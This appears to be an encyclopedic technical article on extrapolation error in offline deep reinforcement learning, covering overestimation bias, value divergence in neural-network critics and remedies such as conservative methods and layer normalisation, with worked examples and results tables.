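# Extrapolation Error in Deep Reinforcement Learning: False High Values for Untried Actions and Unvisited States

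## Learned values and the gaps in their data

Extrapolation error is the error a reinforcement-learning system makes when it estimates the value of actions and states it has not experienced. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them; in deep reinforcement learning, it stores what it learns in a neural network. The network outputs a value for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and nothing in the output shows that the value is unfounded. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained standard algorithms on recorded experience without letting them act for themselves. The resulting agents performed far worse than the agents that had collected the recordings, and their value estimates became unstable or grew without limit.

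Extrapolation error can make a value estimate too high or too low. Overestimates do more harm because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value.

### States, rewards and values

At each step, an agent observes a state s, such as a board position or a robot's joint angles, and takes an action a. The environment returns a new state s′ and a reward r, a number that scores the step. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Work on extrapolation error nearly always adds a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after a delay of one step and about 3.5 after ten.

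Two functions summarise the future under a given policy. The state value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s and following π.

The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no plan or model of its surroundings, because it can choose the available action with the largest Q-value.

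### A three-state chain

Take three states, A, B and C. The action "forward" leads from A to B, from B to C, and from C out of the chain, which ends the episode. Only the last move pays, and it pays 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always moves forward has these values:

- V(C) = 10
- V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Neither A nor B gives any reward. B's value of 9 comes entirely from what B leads to, which philosophers call instrumental value. The agent stores this estimate as a cached value, so it can look up the number without working out again that C follows B and that C gives a reward. This saves a great deal of computation, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the experience the agent learned it from.

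Values also depend on what the agent will do next. Suppose the agent can also choose "stop" in B, which ends the episode at once with a reward of 1. If it always stops there, V(B) is 1 and V(A) is 0.9, which are lower than before even though the room and the rewards are the same. The best policy chooses the action with the larger Q-value, which is forward, since Q(B, forward) = 9 and Q(B, stop) = 1.

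Even a state with a negative reward can have a high value. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a three-state example that uses average reward instead of a discounted sum. The only route to a large reward M runs through a middle state with a reward of −1. They identify reward with terminal goals (ends in themselves) and value with instrumental ones, and they worry about reward functions that confuse the two. If the designer credits the middle state with M/20, and the large reward is hard to revisit, the best policy under the altered rewards is to stay in the middle state forever, at a true average reward of −1. That failure comes from a wrong reward function, whereas extrapolation error can occur even when the rewards are correct, because it is an error in estimating what leads to them.

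### How the numbers get there

The sums above relied on a map of the chain. A learner usually has no map, only recorded transitions of the form (s, a, r, s′): in this state, this action earned this reward and led to that state. Q-learning, the most common way of turning such records into values, computes a target for each one,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, and moves Q(s, a) towards it. This is the Bellman target, after the equation that the true values of the best policy satisfy. Where the episode ends, the second term is zero.

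Suppose the records cover "forward" in all three states and "stop" in B, and every estimate starts at zero. Each pass through the records computes targets from the previous pass's estimates, then replaces those estimates with the targets.

| Pass | Q(A, forward) | Q(B, forward) | Q(B, stop) | Q(C, forward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
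| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The reward at the end of the chain travels back one state per pass. After the second pass, the estimate for A still reflects stopping at B, because "forward" at B had no value yet when the algorithm computed the target for A.

Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and add up the rewards received. Bootstrapping lets the learner use single transitions and combine pieces of different episodes, but it relies on estimates that may be wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues state that when a learner uses stored records and keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, its estimates converge to the true optimal values if every possible transition has some chance of being sampled, repeatedly. A dataset with gaps does not meet this condition.

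Tables don't work well for camera images or robot joints, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns Q-values. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. The algorithm draws random batches of transitions from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so it can learn from each transition many times. Most implementations also compute the target with an older copy of the network, so that the target doesn't change at every update.

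Continuous actions raise a further difficulty because no algorithm can check them all to find the maximum value. A robot arm, for example, can apply any torque within a range. Actor-critic methods therefore use two networks: a critic that estimates Q and an actor that proposes an action for each state. The critic's target becomes r + γQ(s′, a′), where the actor supplies a′, and the actor is trained to propose actions with high Q estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a generic version of the algorithm in which the actor's update takes states from the buffer but actions from the actor itself, with a code comment warning against taking the actions from the buffer. Nothing in this procedure keeps the actor's actions close to those the agent has tried.

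### Where the data come from

How much this matters depends on whether the agent can still act. In on-policy learning, the current policy collects data, the algorithm uses the data to improve that policy, and the improved policy collects new data. Off-policy learning can also use transitions that another policy produced. Q-learning is off-policy because its target does not depend on how the agent chose the recorded action.

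Off-policy agents, however, usually keep collecting data as they learn. The agent adds the results of its actions to the buffer and trains on the mixture of old and new data. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this keeps the buffer closely correlated with the current policy, so algorithms described as off-policy had seldom been trained on data very different from what their own policies would produce. If such an agent overrates an action, it will probably try the action soon and record the result.

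In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch reinforcement learning", the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, and the new policy acts in the environment only after training. The dataset comes from a behaviour policy, which may be an older program, a human operator or a mixture of unknown sources. Switching to offline learning can take very little new code. Levine and colleagues describe doing it with ordinary Q-learning by filling the buffer with the dataset in advance and setting the number of new steps to zero.

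Levine and colleagues illustrate the appeal of offline learning with medicine, where hospitals hold long records of treatments and outcomes but cannot let a half-trained policy experiment on patients. One could train a policy without Q-values, simply to imitate the physicians in the records, but it would have no systematic way to do better than them. To improve on the records, a policy must at some point depart from them, so the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if the physician had done something else. Levine and colleagues call these questions counterfactual queries. A tidier dataset would not remove them, because they arise from the purpose of offline learning.

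### Untried actions and unvisited states

If state B also had a side door leading to a room D, and nobody in the dataset ever opened it, the data would have two different gaps. Taking the side door is an untried action, because the data include B but not that action. D is an unvisited state, so the data include neither D nor any action taken there. Researchers call both gaps "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The shared term makes them easy to confuse, but offline training treats them very differently.

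Each update uses the critic twice. It corrects Q(s, a) for a recorded state-action pair, and it reads Q(s′, a′) to form the target. The next state s′ comes from the dataset, but a′ comes from the maximum or from the actor. To update Q(A, forward), the algorithm evaluates every action available in B, including the side door, although no record will ever correct the side door's value. No recorded transition ends in room D, so no target uses its value.

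Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) base their method in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* on this asymmetry. They observe that offline training queries the critic on unseen actions but never on out-of-distribution states, though the policy may well reach such states when it runs.

| Estimate | Does training correct it? | Does training read it? | Does the agent read it when it runs? |
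|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action in a recorded state, e.g. Q(B, forward) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untried action in a recorded state, e.g. Q(B, side door) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any action in an unvisited state, e.g. in D | No | No | Yes, if the agent gets there |

The rule has edge cases. When a recording stops mid-episode, its last state has no recorded action, but training still evaluates the critic there. Some methods also train on synthetic transitions from a learned model of the environment, and these can include states that nobody visited. For ordinary algorithms, though, the two gaps are clearly separated and matter at different times. A wrong value for an untried action can corrupt learning by entering the targets for other states, while a wrong value for an unvisited state has no effect until the agent is deployed.

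The two are still connected, because an untried action often leads to an unvisited state. If the critic overrates the side door, the agent opens it and enters D, where all of the critic's values are extrapolations. A separate actor doesn't help there, because its choice of action is also an extrapolation. An agent can also reach unfamiliar states without a bad critic. Levine and colleagues cite a result for pure imitation of perfect examples, in which the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode's length, because one mistake can take the policy into states its examples never covered.

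When values are stored in a table, an untried action keeps its initial value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset therefore behaves as if every untried action ended the episode and gave a reward equal to that value. If the programmer starts the table at zero, the side door stays at zero and the agent goes forward instead, which has a value of 9. If the programmer starts it at 20, the side door stays at 20 however long training continues on the same data, even though that is more than any return possible in the recorded chain.

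A neural network uses the same weights to produce all its outputs, so the value of an untried action may not keep its starting value. Every correction to Q(B, forward) can also shift Q(B, side door), and no data corrects the second value. Fujimoto and colleagues say only that the estimate may be arbitrarily bad without enough similar data. This leaves open whether the estimate tends to be high or low, how far from the data it goes wrong, and what the agent does with it.

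## How a wrong guess about an untried action spreads

Suppose a dataset records a move from state s₀ to state s₁ with no reward. The only action it records in s₁ ends the episode with a reward of 1. A second, untried action in s₁ would end the episode with no reward, so its true value is 0, but the network estimates it at 5.

The Bellman target for the move into s₁ uses the larger of the two estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × max(1, 5) = 4.5, when it should be 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Training moves the estimate for s₀ towards 4.5. The state before s₀ then gets a target of 4.05 instead of 0.81, and the error continues back through the recorded episodes, shrinking by a tenth at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is common, the error takes 69 steps to halve.

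No recorded transition corrects these errors. Once the estimate for s₀ reaches 4.5, it equals its target, so the training loss on that transition is zero. A developer who watches only the loss will think the value is accurate.

The error reduces the agent's reward when it acts. Suppose s₀ also has a recorded action that ends the episode with a reward of 2, the most the agent can earn from s₀. The agent moves to s₁ instead because it estimates that move to be worth 4.5, then takes the untried action and gets no reward.

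A guess of −5 would have done no harm here, because max(1, −5) is 1, so the target is still correct. A low guess matters only when the untried action is better than the recorded ones. The agent then misses an improvement but can still use the best action in the data. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) makes the general point that greedy action selection passes on overestimates more readily than underestimates. Training an actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly has much the same effect as taking the maximum.

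### Why the maximum turns noise into bias

The example assumed a high guess. With several actions to choose from, errors that are zero on average are enough. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, considered a state where all m actions have the same true value and the approximator adds an independent error to each, uniformly distributed between −ε and +ε. No single action has a biased estimate. The largest of the estimates does:

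E[largest error] = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

On average, m random points on a line from 0 to 1 divide it into m + 1 gaps of equal length, so the average position of the rightmost point is m/(m + 1). Stretching the line to length 2ε and shifting it to start at −ε gives the formula for the bias. The bias is ε/3 for two actions and about 0.82ε for ten. The discount factor multiplies this bias when the bias enters a target.

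The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values. If the best action's value exceeds the others by too much for the errors to change the ranking, taking the maximum selects the right action and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected large biases in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and smaller ones in games, where few moves are good.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) bounds the overestimate without assuming that errors are uniformly distributed. If m equally good actions have errors that sum to zero, with a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Unless all the errors are zero, at least one must be positive, which makes the largest estimate too high.

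Bootstrapping then adds up the bias from successive states. In a long chain where every state has ten equally good actions and fresh errors between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the bias b settle at about 7.4, the solution to b = 0.9(b + 0.82). With a discount factor of 0.99 it settles at about 81, although no individual error is larger than 1.

Thrun and Schwartz saw a similar effect in a simulated robot that had five actions and earned 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. With one type of neural network, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, even though no true value could exceed 1. They also calculated that, in the worst case, learning a 60-step path with five actions would fail once the approximation error ε exceeded about 0.009.

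The standard remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, since an action that one set overrates by chance may get a lower value from the other. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the popular deep version, Double DQN, directly trains only one value function. Its two sets of estimates stay correlated, and overestimation persists. Their algorithm, which trains two value functions, beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation further.

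This remedy deals with noise, which more data would also reduce, but it can't make up for having no data on an action. If both networks return 5 for the untried action in s₁, the target is still 4.5.

### Three causes, and a formula

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to a mismatch between the state-action pairs in the dataset and those the current policy would visit. The example above illustrates absent data, one of the three causes they name.

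Model bias arises when the environment is random and the dataset contains too few attempts at an action in a given state to represent its outcomes accurately. Suppose an action leads to a prize one time in ten, and the dataset contains three attempts, one of which won the prize. Q-learning on this data treats the chance as one in three. If the prize is worth 10, it values the action at about 3.3 instead of 1, before discounting.

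Their last cause, training mismatch, can occur even with enough data. Training draws transitions uniformly from the dataset, so the network fits common state-action pairs more closely than rare ones. If the new policy prefers actions that are rare in the data, it relies on the values the network fits worst. Giving rare pairs more weight helps only if the dataset contains them.

For values stored in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the error exactly. Write e(s, a) for the true value of a pair under policy π minus the value learned from the dataset, so that an overestimate makes e negative. Let p be the real probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s, let p_B be the frequency in the dataset, and let Q_B be the learned value. Then

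e(s, a) = Σ [p(s′|s, a) − p_B(s′|s, a)] · [r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q_B(s′, a′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) Σ π(a′|s′) e(s′, a′),

where the sums run over next states s′ and next actions a′. The first part is the error that starts at this pair. It is the gap between real and recorded transition probabilities, weighted by how much value the learner sees in each outcome. The rest is the error inherited from later pairs. Absent data enters through the first part, because a pair with no records behaves as if it ended the episode and paid its initial value. Training mismatch doesn't appear, since a table stores each pair separately.

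In the worked example, the untried action has e = 0 − 5 = −5. The move from s₀ to s₁ is in the dataset and always has the same outcome, so the first part of its error is zero. The rest comes from the untried action and is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. This error is larger in size than the gap of 3.6 between 4.5 and 0.9 because the formula measures error against the value of the policy the agent will follow, which takes the untried action and earns nothing.

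The formula also shows that a policy's values are guaranteed to be exact, whatever the rewards, only if the recorded transition probabilities match the real ones for every state-action pair the policy visits. One record of each pair is enough when outcomes are deterministic, but random outcomes may require infinitely many.

Fujimoto and colleagues show with a small example that the problem doesn't depend on neural networks. The example has two states, X and Y, and two actions, "press" and "wait". Pressing in X gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The dataset contains only the best behaviour, which is to press in X, moving to Y, and wait in Y, moving back to X. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value from similar states where the action was taken. With a discount factor of 0.9, it correctly estimates 5.26 for pressing in X and 4.74 for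 waiting in Y. But the dataset records pressing only in X, so the method also assigns 5.26 to pressing in Y, and the agent presses in both states. The false value never enters a target in this method, and every recorded state-action pair has the right value, but the policy is still bad because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate.

### The Hopper experiments

To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward by applying torques to its joints. They trained agents with DDPG, a standard actor-critic method for continuous actions. In each experiment, one agent acted and produced the data, and another learned from those data without acting.

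| Experiment | Data for the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent experienced over 1 million training steps, with large random noise added to its actions |
| Concurrent | The buffer of an agent that is learning at the same time, with smaller noise; both agents train on it for 1 million steps |
| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a fully trained agent |

The passive agent did much worse in all three experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the returns the passive agent earned when they ran it. In the final-buffer experiment, the estimates were highly unstable even though the noise was meant to give broad coverage. In the imitation experiment, the agent had only good examples, but it soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken. Its value estimates grew rapidly, and it failed to learn.

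In the concurrent experiment, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same transitions, but only one of them acted in the environment. The passive agent did worse in every trial, and its values diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. This result surprised Fujimoto and colleagues most, and they conclude that the difference between the two initial policies was enough to cause it. The agents start with different random weights, so they overrate different actions. Only the acting agent tries the actions it overrates, so the transitions in the shared buffer correct mainly its mistakes and few of the passive agent's.

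Two further results support this explanation. BCQ, an algorithm that allows only actions resembling the data, kept its values stable on the same three datasets. Random actions can cover nearly everything in very small tasks, and DDPG itself learned successfully from just 5,000 steps of them on two such tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm.

### The dispute over diverse data

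In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) disputed how general the failure is. They trained deep Q-networks (DQN) on 60 Atari games in the usual way and saved all of the roughly 50 million transitions each agent experienced. They then trained new agents offline on these logs, without constraining the new policies to stay close to the data. They reported scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the fully trained original agent.

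| Offline algorithm | Median score | Games (of 60) where it beat the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which estimates the whole distribution of returns | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM, which trains random mixtures of 200 value estimates | 123.8% | 49 |

On most games, standard Q-learning with a newer optimiser was thus enough to beat the agent that had collected the data. These scores somewhat overstate how well offline learning performs, because Agarwal and colleagues tested the agents in the real games throughout training and reported the best result. They note that performance declined if training went on too long, and a purely offline learner could not have used the games to decide when to stop.

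The logs also suit Q-learning unusually well. An Atari controller allows at most 18 actions, and each log records a DQN agent's training from random play to competence. Each log includes many actions that the agent overrated, tried and then learned to avoid. A similar new agent will probably overrate some of the same actions, and the log already contains their results.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removed that variety. For each of nine Atari games, they collected 10 million transitions from a single, partly trained DQN agent, adding some random actions. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all did poorly. Even QR-DQN, the best of them, generally scored below the noisy agent that had collected the data. Falls in score coincided with diverging value estimates. KL-Control, an algorithm designed for offline use, started well and then failed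 as its value estimates diverged downward rather than upward.

The variety of behaviour in the data looks like the main reason for the disagreement, though the experiments also differ in other ways, including the choice of games and the length of training. Dataset size doesn't explain it. When Agarwal and colleagues kept a random tenth of the recorded episodes, about 5 million transitions per game, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the original agent on most of the five games they tested. The same algorithms failed in the single-policy benchmark with twice as much data. Quantity does matter below some level, since performance collapsed and the training loss diverged with 1% of the episodes.

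*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares types of data more directly, on simplified versions of Atari games. These are its scores for Breakout, where higher is better. CQL is conservative Q-learning, a method from Kumar and colleagues that lowers the values of untried actions.

| Source of data | DQN | Imitation | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
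| A learning agent's full history | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Expert play | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

DQN does worst with the expert's data. An expert seldom makes bad moves, so the dataset contains little evidence that they are bad. On Space Invaders, DQN scored 1.29 when trained on a learning agent's history, slightly above BCQ and CQL, so whether a full history is enough can depend on the game.

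Agarwal and colleagues also reran the final-buffer experiment on three simulated robots. DDPG failed again, but TD3, a newer algorithm, clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data and roughly matched BCQ. They concluded that, when data are diverse, extrapolation error may explain the failure only of weak algorithms such as DDPG. TD3's success doesn't show that the error is harmless, because TD3 limits overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate in its targets. The rerun also doesn't change the concurrent and imitation results, but it does show that "standard algorithms fail offline" was too broad a conclusion to draw from DDPG.

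### When the data have no gaps

If variety is what matters, a large enough collection of varied data might solve the problem. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with up to 1 billion transitions per task, a thousand times the usual amount. Their four simulated robotics tasks required long sequences of actions, such as moving many cubes one after another or walking a humanoid through a giant maze. They removed goals that might require generalising beyond the data, and checked that data from the same collection script supported near-perfect performance on versions of the tasks with fewer objects.

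Three common offline value-learning methods and one imitation method were tested on four tasks. None solved all four, and every method failed completely on the hardest cube task. As the data grew, performance often levelled off well below the maximum. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough.

Park and colleagues blame the number of steps over which errors accumulate. To isolate this effect, they built a task called a combination lock, a line of up to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches the end. The dataset covered every action in every state, so there were no untried actions to misjudge.

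They compared ordinary DQN, which uses a new estimate after every step, with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using one. On the longest lock, the second version passes a value back through 64 estimates instead of 4,096. Ordinary DQN got worse faster as the lock grew longer, and its errors were larger in states further from the end. The two versions fit their own training targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the truth. As with s₀ in the worked example, a small training loss meant only that the estimates agreed with one another.

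Complete coverage therefore removes the missing pairs, but errors still accumulate through bootstrapping. Using several recorded rewards per target, with the same network, improved results on many of the robotics tasks. Park and colleagues' own method, which also splits each task into subgoals, was the only one to make real progress on all four, though it didn't master them. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz had recommended putting more real rewards into the targets for the same reason.

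The drawback of using longer stretches of recorded reward is that they measure what the behaviour policy did, including its mistakes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when an algorithm learns only from segments of fixed length, a good policy and a bad one can become indistinguishable, even in a simple environment without randomness and with unlimited data.

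## Why neural networks guess high far from their data

A neural network computes the value of an untried action using weights fitted to other inputs, and the most common design errs by extrapolating in a straight line. Most critics consist of layers of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As an input moves further out in one direction, each unit eventually stops switching between these two responses. Once every unit has stopped, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate.

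Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the line begins almost immediately outside the training data, though in principle it could begin much farther away. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, moving outward from the origin. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. For two-layer networks, they proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of one over the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the same pattern appeared in ordinary networks of various widths and depths.

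Such a network can extrapolate accurately only if the function it is learning is nearly linear. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions correctly when the training data extended in every direction from the origin, but holding one input constant during training made the errors much larger. Networks built from tanh units, which level off, extrapolated tanh functions well but other functions badly.

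### The highest estimate moves to the edge

Suppose a motor's torque a can range from 0 to 1, and the true value of applying it is 10a − 10a². This value peaks at 2.5 when a = 0.5 and falls to 0 when a = 1. The data contain only torques up to 0.3, where the true value is 2.1 and is rising by 4 per unit of torque. A network that fits these data perfectly and then continues in a straight line estimates the value at a = 1 as 2.1 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9. The network has no error on the recorded actions, but it gives its highest estimate to an action whose true value is 0.

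Straight-line extrapolation can rise or fall, but choosing the highest estimate selects the directions in which it rises, much as it selects positive noise. A robot with many joints can vary its actions in many directions, and an upward slope in one of them is enough to pull the chosen action away from the data. Diminishing returns increase the overestimate, because a straight continuation of a flattening curve always lies above it.

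*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) separates untried actions by whether they lie inside the convex hull of the recorded ones, the region an elastic band stretched around them would enclose. If the recorded torques range from −0.4 to 0.6, then 0.1 is inside the hull and 0.9 is outside. Data on both sides constrain the value estimate at 0.1, but there are no data beyond 0.9, so the estimate there can continue the trend at the edge of the data unchecked.

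The hull is only a rough guide. If the recorded drivers steered either left or right around a tree, driving straight ahead is inside the hull but would hit the tree. In continuous control, almost every state also occurs only once and with one action, so in practice the hull has to be based on actions from similar states.

The 2025 paper tested where the highest estimates lie by training critics on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and then training a policy to maximise each critic. The table gives the average length of the policies' actions, where 1 is the maximum. The last column gives the results with layer normalisation, a change to the network explained below.

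| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An action of length 1 is at a corner of the action space, with every joint at its limit, so these policies use nearly full force everywhere. The critics' training targets contained only recorded next actions, so bootstrapping from untried actions can't explain the result. The remaining explanation is the way the network extrapolates. The lengths alone don't prove that every extreme action was overrated, because full force is sometimes right, but full force is unlikely to be right almost everywhere in four such different tasks.

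### How correcting one value moves another

So far the false peak has stayed where extrapolation put it. During training it can rise, because corrections to recorded values also shift the values of untried actions. The neural tangent kernel measures this side effect. For a network f and two inputs x and x′, it is

G(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x changes for a small change in each weight. If a training step on x moves the output at x by G(x, x) units, it moves the output at x′ by G(x′, x) units.

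A simple example is a network with one weight, w, and output f(x) = wx. The gradient with respect to w is ∇f(x) = x, so G(x, x′) = x · x′. If a recorded input is 1 and an untried input is 1.5, an update that raises the output at 1 by 0.1 raises the output at 1.5 by 0.15. The change is proportional to x, so the output changes more at inputs further from zero.

Large ReLU networks have the same leverage because they also become linear far from their data. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, proved for a two-layer network that the kernel between an input and a scaled-up copy of it grows in proportion to the scale, without limit. They also mapped the kernel of a network with two inputs and found that a small change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). The network's predictions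 changed most at the far edge of the map, not near the input where the change was made.

### Self-excitation

Yue and colleagues show how this leverage can make values diverge. Take a single recorded transition. Let x be the recorded state and action, and let x* be the next state together with the action the critic rates highest there. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the estimate and its target:

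u = f(x) − [r + γf(x*)].

A gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηu∇f(x). The output at x therefore changes by −ηuG(x, x), and the output at x* changes by −ηuG(x*, x). Putting both changes into the definition of u gives the error after the step:

new u = [1 + η(γG(x*, x) − G(x, x))] · u.

The error shrinks when G(x, x) is larger than γG(x*, x) and the learning rate is small. If G(x, x) is smaller, the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. With η = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and G(x, x) = 1, the outcomes are very different for two moderate values of the cross term:

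| Cross term G(x*, x) | Error multiplied at each step by | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.945 | about 0.35% of its starting size |
| 1.5 | 1.035 | about 31 times its starting size |

The one-weight network with inputs at 1 and 1.5 is an example of the second row. Suppose every reward in the data is zero, so the true values are zero, and w starts at 1. The estimate is 1 and its target is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. One step raises w to 1.035, which raises the estimate to 1.035 and the target to about 1.397, so the gap between them widens from 0.35 to 0.362.

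Yue and colleagues call this loop self-excitation, in which the wrong guess itself keeps rising. If one fixed wrong guess were only copied backwards through the recorded episodes, the error would stop growing once the earlier estimates matched it.

The equation also allows values to diverge downwards, as they would if w started at −1, but the maximum usually prevents this. When the estimate for an untried action falls, another action soon has the highest estimate and replaces it in the target, while an action whose estimate rises stays there. In the experiments, actions moved to the boundary of the action space as values diverged. Yue and colleagues found that each update raised the estimates of the agent's preferred boundary actions the most, so those estimates stayed highest.

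### A test for divergence

With a whole dataset, the errors form a list and the expression in brackets becomes a matrix. Write X for all the recorded state-action pairs and X* for the pairs used in their targets. Each step multiplies the list of errors by I + ηA, where I is the identity matrix and

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X).

An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors across the dataset that keeps its shape when A acts on it. Each step multiplies that pattern by 1 + ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, its pattern grows and eventually becomes much larger than the rest. Yue and colleagues therefore use the largest eigenvalue as a warning sign and call it the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

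The matrix also explains an older rule of thumb that values can diverge under the "deadly triad" of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning. In a table, correcting one entry doesn't change the others, so the cross term vanishes. If the agent's actions closely resemble the recorded ones, X* is nearly the same as X, and A is roughly (γ − 1)G(X, X), which shrinks errors. Without bootstrapping, the target contains no estimate that could grow without bound. Divergence therefore requires all three, along with a large enough cross term.

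Yue and colleagues tested SEEM by training TD3 on D4RL data with different discount factors. A higher discount factor gives the cross term more weight, and SEEM rose accordingly. Every setting with a positive SEEM ended with value estimates above one million. Within individual runs, the estimates stayed stable until SEEM rose sharply.

### How fast the values grow

In a linear model like the one-weight example, the error grows exponentially. In a deeper network, it can grow even faster. If a ReLU network has L layers and its bias terms are negligible, multiplying every weight by p multiplies the output by p to the power L. Yue and colleagues checked this on a diverging three-layer critic, where making the weights 10 times larger made the output 999.78 times larger. The kernel also grows, by a factor of p to the power 2(L − 1), so as the weights grow, each training step changes the output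 more, which speeds up the growth.

For plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the error becomes infinite after a finite number of steps. With a two-layer network, one divided by the size of the error should fall in a straight line to zero. Yue and colleagues tested this by training a two-layer critic on 100 random state-action pairs from an artificial task in which an agent moves around a plane and never receives any reward, so every true value is zero. A line fitted to one divided by the error over steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and when they continued training, the network collapsed at that step and returned invalid numbers. According to the fitted line, the size of the error at step 500 was only about 7, so a developer watching the values would have had little sign of how close the collapse was.

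Most practical critics use the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate η at every step, however steep the gradient. In a network with P weights, the norm of the weight vector then grows linearly with slope η√P, and the output of an L-layer network grows as the number of steps to the power L. On D4RL tasks with three-layer critics, the weight norm grew linearly and the values grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps.

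### Layer normalisation

If the loop arises because updates at recorded inputs strongly change predictions at distant ones, a different network design should weaken it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their spread before passing them to the ReLU units, so doubling all the outputs does not change the result. Far from the data, predictions then level off instead of rising linearly, and the kernel between a recorded input and a distant one stays below a fixed bound. Yue and colleagues prove this bound for a two-layer network, but they describe the step from a bounded kernel to a smaller SEEM as an intuition.

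On a two-legged walking task, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the values stable. Dropout and weight decay, two common ways of preventing overfitting, made little difference. Yue and colleagues also compared designs on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches the goal in a maze. They started from Diffusion Q-learning, which already trains its policy to imitate the data. On the D4RL scale, 0 is roughly random play and 100 is expert performance.

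| Critic design | Large maze, "play" data | Large maze, "diverse" data |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.0 | 2.1 |
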